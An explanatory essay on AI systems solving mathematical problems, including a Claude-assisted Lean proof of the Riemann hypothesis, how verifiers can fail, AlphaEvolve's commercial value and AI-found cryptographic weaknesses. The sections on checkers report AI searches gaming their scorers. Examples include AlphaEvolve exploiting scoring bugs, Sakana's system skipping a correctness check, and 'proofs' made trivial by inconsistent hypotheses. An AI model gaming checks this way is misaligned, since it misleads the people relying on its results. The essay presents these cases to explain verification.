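General models have also solved open problems without using Lean during the search. The Decoder considers some of these results more impressive than those of AlphaProof Nexus, because the model has to keep a long argument correct by itself. Results found without Lean are also harder to trust until somebody checks them.

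Sometimes a specialized system checked a general model's argument. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument for Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls problem 728 the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found in the literature. A DeepMind agent based on Gemini Deep Think solved the main case of problem 1051, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a later 8,513-line Lean version of that work.

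Liam Price, an Englishman with no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Problem 1196. Nature reports that the solution's strategy surprised specialists, unlike earlier AI solutions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI asked the mathematicians Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Tim Gowers to review the proof, and Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics".

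People and models often share the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger's proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, which concerns matrices. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a promising lead, but say they developed, verified and wrote the final proof themselves.

### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

In August, Anthropic announced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and whose zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros except the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the remaining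 zeros. Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

Anthropic describes how this happened. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. He mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

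The proof combines several earlier papers. Roughly, Claude set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line and zeros off it contribute with opposite signs, then used an inequality to limit how many zeros could be off the line. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians and two outside experts examined the proof, and a third Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a version that passed Lean's checks.

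Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* agreed that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, but called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

### OpenAI's autumn releases

In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. Moalla and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats the problem as solved. But in November, Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only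 one solved of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

Anthropic published a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the same month. The theorem was proved in the 1990s, so this was translation rather than discovery. h1 still can't do a job this large, because it works on one file at a time. Moalla and colleagues say such a job needs many files and agents that share their intermediate results.

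OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706 and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the collection as a mixture of manuscripts and Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Perlavisión reports that some mathematicians fear a "slopocalypse", in which useless, hard-to-check proofs overwhelm the field.

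### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct, after dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independent programs had accepted it.

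The method starts from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar result about polynomials. A polynomial can have a repeated zero, as (*x* − 1)³ does at 1, where the zero has multiplicity three. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If someone can build one with a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of an equation, that equation has at most 10 solutions. Checking multiplicity involves differentiation, the calculus operation that finds slopes, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

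Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each link serves as one more repetition of a zero. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler problem and "guided us to the right situation". Claude then suggested how long the chain should be. Counting primes up to *X* takes √*X* links, or a thousand links for primes up to a million.

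Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result about Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November, so another company's AI may also have helped. Lean can confirm the theorem but not who contributed what, and Alpöge is the only source for that. His employer also had a commercial interest in the story, because it went public that same week.

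Few people had expected a proof so soon. Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably require a new kind of mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields, and about a month before the announcement he suggested 2050 as a possible date. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given AI a 10 per cent chance of solving another million-dollar problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

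International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no person yet fully understands it. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that Lean checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes Lean's checks will very probably satisfy him, but he still has to work to understand it.

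Alessandro Maria Masullo also had a possible proof. For months he had been circulating a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made the draft public hours after Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it, and thezvi reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

The verified proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those that leave 1 when divided by 4. Other versions of the hypothesis remain open.

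As of December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. No journal had yet published a complete human-readable version. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

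### How did developers train these models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their leading models on rewards after imitation training, but have disclosed little about which problems they use, what checks the answers or how long the training lasts. Moalla and colleagues call most such models black boxes and say they can't measure how much of the older benchmark problems the models had already seen, so for some tests they chose models that predate the problems.

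This secrecy limits what we can learn from comparing general and specialized systems. A company could reward a general model for every Lean proof that the kernel accepts, which would be much the same method as AlphaProof's in a bigger model, and outsiders couldn't tell from the results. General models have made a separate prover with its own training loop unnecessary for many open problems, but they may have had the same kind of training that made AlphaProof good.

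Like AlphaEvolve's models, the models behind these results had learned from rewards as well as by imitation, so their success doesn't weaken the premise about search with a model trained only by imitation. The failure of the smaller Gemini models on the nine Erdős problems doesn't support the premise either, because those models differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro in size as well as in training. Running the basic agent with a base model would be a fairer test, but the base model might do badly just because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions, and it may not even edit the file properly. Researchers would first have to teach it the format, for example by showing it a few human-written sessions to copy.

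## What happens when the checker is wrong or missing?

Every system described so far relies on a verifier, but passing one verifier can mean much less than passing another. The table below starts with the strictest kind.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The statement follows from the axioms | The statement doesn't mean what its author intended, or the kernel has a bug |
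| Exact arithmetic on a construction | This object has the property tested | The designer tested the wrong property |
| Test suite | The program worked on these inputs | It fails on inputs nobody tried |
| Simulator | The design worked in a model of the world | The model leaves out something important |
| Learned grader | The answer resembles answers that earned high marks | It sounds right but isn't |

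In the kissing problem, the arithmetic has to be exact because rounding could hide a tiny overlap between two balls, and any overlap makes the arrangement invalid. Computers usually round, so most programming languages work out 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. If every coordinate is a whole number, a computer can compare the distances without rounding.

A simulator is a program that imitates part of the real world. A drone might fly perfectly in a simulator that leaves out wind. A learned grader is a model trained to predict the marks that people, or another grader, would give.

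### Why search makes small errors matter

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong answers. If one candidate in a thousand is right, then out of a million candidates it accepts all 1,000 right answers and 999 of the 999,000 wrong ones, so only about half of the answers it accepts are right.

In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is right and a share *f* of the wrong ones pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

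*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here is the result for the same verifier, with *f* at 0.1 per cent, on problems of increasing difficulty:

| Share of candidates that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% |

The verifier is equally strict in each case, but on harder problems, correct answers make up a smaller share of the answers that pass. Open problems, where a correct answer would be most valuable, tend to be at the bottom of the table.

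More attempts don't improve these percentages, because they produce more false passes along with more right answers. Even if a problem has no solution, this verifier has a 63 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer within 1,000 attempts.

A second verifier can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first, but it adds nothing if it makes the same ones. If each verifier independently passes one wrong answer in a thousand, only one wrong answer in a million gets past both. When 0.1 per cent of the candidates are right, adding the second verifier raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

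The formula treats *f* as fixed, which is too optimistic for a guided search. AlphaEvolve builds on high-scoring programs, so a program that gets a false high score through a trick can have many descendants that use the same trick. Outcome training has a similar problem because it reinforces any trick that earns a reward.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured the effect of false passes on two sets of short programming problems. They let models try repeatedly until a program passed the standard tests, then ran a larger set of tests to see which programs really worked. Weaker models produced more false passes, so some couldn't match a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they had. When a false pass carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

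### Exploited scorers

The impossibly high scores that Georgiev and colleagues saw in an early AlphaEvolve run came from mistakes in their scoring program. Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a mathematical function must never exceed 1, and the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. A function that spikes to 50 between two of these points will pass. A person probably wouldn't propose that function, but a search that tries millions may well find it, especially if the spike raises the score.

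Attempts to speed up code for graphics chips have produced similar false records. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some of this code run 10 to 100 times faster. When other programmers timed the code, they found that one of the supposedly faster programs was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the testing code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

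### Proving the wrong statement

A proof kernel prevents this kind of cheating in the proof itself, but not mistakes in the statement being proved. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Lean blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

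Nobody can prove that version, since it is false. The opposite mistake is worse, because it makes a hard theorem trivial. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem. Here is a "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture that works this way:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
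  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The conclusion, that *n* is the sum of two primes, is fine. But the condition `h` limits the theorem to natural numbers below 0, and there aren't any, so Lean accepts a one-line proof.

Xena estimates that, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

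Even an expert may struggle to check a statement if it depends on many new definitions. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

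### A false proof that passed two kernels

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it.

The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces the failure to a missing check in the kernel's code for certain complex data types. The bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

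The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel missed, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Separate kernels therefore aren't always independent in the sense the calculation above requires. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because AI models had become good enough to find them.

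Lean has since gained two checkers designed to rule out such mistakes. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. A separate tool helped prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method.

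### How Lean users checked the Riemann proof

The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude tested all of this in November. Nobody could read the whole proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through four questions from Buzzard's blog post: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid.

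The first question was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a short statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to the proof.

Compiling the Riemann proof meant having Lean process all 175,187 files, which can require a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The dozens of people who compiled the Riemann proof reported no errors and got the same output file.

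Next, the communities had to check that the code had not changed the meaning of the statement. A large project can redefine a symbol so that a theorem looks familiar but means something else. Volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

The volunteers also listed every axiom behind the proof and found only the three that Lean normally uses. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume a hard step, or even the hypothesis itself. Rute had argued that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

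Finally, several kernels checked the proof from an export, a plain list of definitions and proof steps. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with its own checking, but an export doesn't run anything. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that nanoda finished in 28 minutes using 80 threads. Con-leche and con-ron accepted the proof too.

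Using several kernels mattered here because parts of the code skip the checks Lean usually makes before a proof reaches the kernel, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The false Collatz disproof had also skipped these checks.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof after one day, before all the checks had finished. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the complete export.

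Further evidence came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that all six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The proof could now be wrong only if all six missed the same error, or if Mathlib's short statement means something different from what number theorists think it means. Both seem extremely unlikely.

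### Certain but not understood

The kernels could confirm that the hypothesis is true, but not show why. The original code has no comments. Alpöge also produced a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he didn't publish it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide meant to explain the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. As of 22 November, his draft still relied on the Lean code for thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

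Checking the Riemann proof took days, but mathematicians have barely begun to understand it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson had the opposite problem in 1998, when they announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges packs spheres as tightly as possible. They understood their argument but couldn't fully check it. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99 per cent sure it was right. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

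Mathematicians wanted a proof partly for the new ideas it might contain. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

### Where there is no verifier

Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

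In the experimental sciences, verifying an answer requires an experiment, which is slow. Researchers can test whether a drug candidate kills a bacterium, but they can't do this for millions of candidates, and finding out whether the drug is safe for people takes years. A simulator is much faster, but a search that relies on one may find molecules that work only in the simulator.

Business and policy are harder still. Suppose a city raises its bus fares and ridership falls. Nobody can rerun the year with the old fares to see how much of the fall the increase caused. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about how to weigh the extra revenue against the lost passengers. An AI system that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still be poor at such questions. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such a system would also struggle to plan a wedding.

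### Training with learned graders

Developers can still use outcome training in these fields by replacing the verifier with a learned grader. The usual danger is that the model learns to raise its score without improving its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one large grader as a stand-in for human judgment and training smaller graders to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller graders. The smaller graders' scores kept rising, but the large grader's scores rose at first and then fell. The decline came later when the smaller graders had more parameters or more training data.

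Another approach gives the grader a checklist. For a question about a child's fever, the list might include asking the child's age, naming the symptoms that need urgent care and giving a safe dose. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used a language model to grade answers to medical and science questions against such lists. Training on these grades worked better than training on a single overall rating. But the checklist only covers what its author thought to include, and a model may learn to mention every item without giving good advice.

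*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and learns from a grader that scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it lists, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. The proof-writing model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

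Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof works, so DeepSeek could compare its grader's scores with expert judgments. A company training a model to write business strategies would have to wait years to see how the chosen ones turned out, and it would never learn how the rejected ones would have done.

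## What is superhuman performance worth to science and business?

The case for training AI to do more than imitate people depends on the assumption that results better than the best human ones are very valuable. Most of the business figures concern AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by rewriting them. Google uses it on its own computers and also sells it, so nearly all of these figures come from Google or its customers.

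### AlphaEvolve inside Google

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) describes gains in running data centers and training Gemini. Novikov and colleagues reported other gains in May 2026.

| Use | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centers | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide | Vuskovic and Nawalgaria |
| Training Gemini | One important piece of code runs 23% faster, which cuts training time by 1% | Vuskovic and Nawalgaria |
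| Designing Google's next AI chips | An unusual circuit went into the chip (no figure given) | Novikov and colleagues |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Novikov and colleagues |
| Planning the flow of power in a grid | A model finds workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% | Novikov and colleagues |

The two Gemini figures are consistent if the code accounted for about 5 per cent of the training time. Code that runs 23 per cent faster finishes in about 19 per cent less time, and 19 per cent of 5 per cent is about 1 per cent of the whole run. Speeding up the code further could not have shortened the run by more than about 5 per cent in total.

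The DNA and power-grid results are further from practical use than they sound. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from a reference copy. PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, says only that better data "might" reveal new disease-causing mutations. In the grid problem, a workable solution meets demand without breaking physical limits, such as how much power a line can carry. Kohli and Vahdat say in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve showed its potential to stabilize grids "in simulations".

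### Why 0.7 per cent matters to Google

Finding a better algorithm costs about the same whether it will run on one computer or a million, and copying it is almost free. Its value therefore depends on how much computing it affects.

An improvement that cuts computing costs by 0.7 per cent would save $280 million a year for a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, and $700 for one that spends $100,000. If the improvement costs $30,000 to find and stays useful for three years, it pays for itself only if the company spends more than about $1.4 million a year on computing.

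To save money, recovered computing capacity also has to replace something the company would otherwise buy. A better schedule may save nothing at a firm whose computers sit idle half the time.

A large percentage improvement can be worth fairly little. FM Logistic, a warehouse company, reports that AlphaEvolve improved its routes by 10.4 percent, which saves staff over 15,000 kilometers of travel a year. If they move at 10 kilometers an hour, that saves about 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job.

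### What customers pay for

AlphaEvolve went on general sale on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from customers. Klarna, a payments company, says it doubled the speed of one of its largest training systems after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports that early tests improved forecasting accuracy by more than 22 per cent and cut running time by over 90 per cent.

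Most of these customers compared AlphaEvolve's programs with the code they already had. A program can beat a company's old one and still be worse than what a good specialist would have written, so such gains don't show superhuman performance. They may be worth just as much to the customers, who want better code whether or not a person could have written it.

The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to develop a computer model of its supply network, and says that several earlier attempts had failed. The model also reproduces the decisions that human planners make. BASF benefits from this close match, although AlphaEvolve reached it by search.

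AlphaEvolve customers have to supply a program that scores each attempt, and this takes work. Coolblue, an online retailer, wanted to forecast demand without running out of stock, so its score combined short-term and longer-term accuracy and heavily penalized forecasts that were too low. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that the search will exploit anything the score leaves out. The total cost to a customer therefore includes writing a good scoring program as well as the fee for the service, which Google's announcement doesn't give.

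### Which results have outsiders checked?

InfoQ found no independent benchmarks supporting the performance figures in the announcement. Outsiders would need access to Google's data centers to check the 0.7 per cent figure, and to Klarna's training system to check Klarna's figure. AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions are much easier to verify because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

Published code is a middle case. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a company process a customer's data without being able to read it but is very slow. Within 24 hours on 100 of Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times as fast and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

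The biggest single improvement came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which cut one step from 6.3 to about 3.4 milliseconds. The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. A person still had to review the winning program before adding it to the library. Most of the researchers work at Google, so this isn't an independent test, but they link to code that others can inspect and run.

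### Famous results and useful ones

That format conversion saves time whenever the operation runs, though it isn't a great discovery. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be famous but would change little in everyday computing.

The computer scientist Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is certain to give the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude removes that condition. But programmers were already using a version of the test that picks some numbers at random and almost never makes a mistake, so the proof doesn't make their software faster.

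The proof has more value within mathematics. Many theorems begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and some of them no longer need that assumption. Mathematicians get this benefit as soon as they trust the proof, even if nobody understands it. They will need to understand it to use its ideas on a different problem.

Search can also improve mathematicians' understanding, even when its results are small or it finds nothing new. Terence Tao, quoted in Novikov and colleagues' update, says that AlphaEvolve lets mathematicians quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find.

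Rediscovery is harder to value. Researchers at Old Dominion University report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for how death rates change with age, with no prior knowledge of the literature. But the training data for the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve probably included descriptions of the formula, so the result is weak evidence that AlphaEvolve could find an unknown law.

### Finding a flaw before an attacker does

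In cryptography, it matters a lot who makes a discovery first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. HAWK was meant to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break many of the signature methods now in use. It was a candidate for a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

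Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest keys, the attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that HAWK's developer then withdrew it from the NIST process. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no one had to replace it in millions of devices.

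This attack was easy to check because anyone can run the code against a weaker version and see whether it recovers the key, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, still needs far too much computing to run. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If checking takes longer than discovery, finding more results with a model doesn't help much until people can check them.

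### The lattice papers and the rumors

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption methods rely on certain problems about these grids being hard to solve. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra structure that makes them more efficient. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

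The algorithm is faster only on extremely large problems. Suppose an older method takes 2^(*n*/10) steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. These formulas are made up, but the second grows in a similar way to Anthropic's:

| Size *n* | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰² steps | 2¹⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴¹⁰ steps | 2¹⁴⁴ steps |

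The new method is much worse on small problems, slightly better at a size of about 1,000, and much better above that. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size at 256 and increase security by using more components, which increases the computation the new attack needs.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest version of either standard. The group of outside cryptographers recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work. It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

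The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems, and that it had tried and failed to turn the attack into a practical threat. Anthropic did say that the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the feature the attack exploits. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that the company published machine-checked proofs of the results.

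News of Anthropic's findings leaked after the company presented them at a private meeting of cryptographers, and the rumors were much more alarming than the findings. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that Elon Musk repeated a claim that AI researchers had broken RSA-2048, which protects banks and many other systems. Anthropic never claimed this. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" instead of reassuring people itself.

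Anthropic's shares rose 15.5 per cent on the Monday of the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The article gives no reason for the rise, so it doesn't show that investors were rewarding the research.

This attack threatens nobody today, but a practical one would, because Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Someone who found a practical attack first could keep it secret and read other people's messages. They could also copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. If a friendly laboratory finds the flaw first, users have time to switch.

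Anthropic could not have removed the danger by deciding not to look for attacks, because others are clearly looking too. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Failed attacks are also useful, and the group asks laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the laboratories tried to break them.

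### Betting billions on learning without people

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, has raised money to build something much more ambitious, a "superlearner" that starts without human text. *The Superlearner* (2026), by Index Ventures, one of the company's investors, states the company's thesis as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself".

Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* puts the company's value at $5.1 billion and lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's AI fund among its investors. Kahn calls its $1.1 billion seed round, the first major round of investment in a start-up, Europe's largest ever.

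Some investors are also suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable will use Google's cloud service and Nvidia's chips, so part of the money may return to them as payment. Nvidia is also helping to design Ineffable's computing systems. By September, Ineffable had hired six senior people as "cofounders", including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

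Investors could justify a valuation of $5.1 billion even if they thought the plan would probably fail. If success would make the company worth $100 billion and failure would leave it worth nothing, a chance of success of just over 5 per cent would justify the price, ignoring the long wait and later fundraising. Index Ventures describes its investment as in some ways "the ultimate people bet". The investment reflects how valuable investors think success would be and how highly they rate Silver, but it is poor evidence that human knowledge is the limit.

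Ineffable now has to show progress to its investors, and it competes for researchers with other young companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. Kahn says departures to rivals have fed a perception that DeepMind is struggling. A laboratory under this kind of pressure has a reason to pursue impressive results even if they earn little money directly, because they help it attract staff and investors.

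### How much does a verdict teach?

Outcome training may be an expensive way to get such results. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it is extremely inefficient because a model may write a very long answer and learn only whether the answer passed.

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin flip. If a model passes with probability *p*, each verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

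This is 1 bit when *p* is 50 per cent, 0.08 bits when it is 1 per cent, and about 0.00002 bits when it is one in a million, so a predictable verdict provides almost no information.

Next-word prediction gives feedback on every word. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in four, each word carries 2 bits, so a 10,000-word text carries about 20,000 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict on a 10,000-word attempt at a proof gives at most 1 bit, and the model takes longer to write the attempt than to read a text of the same length because it has to produce the words one after another.

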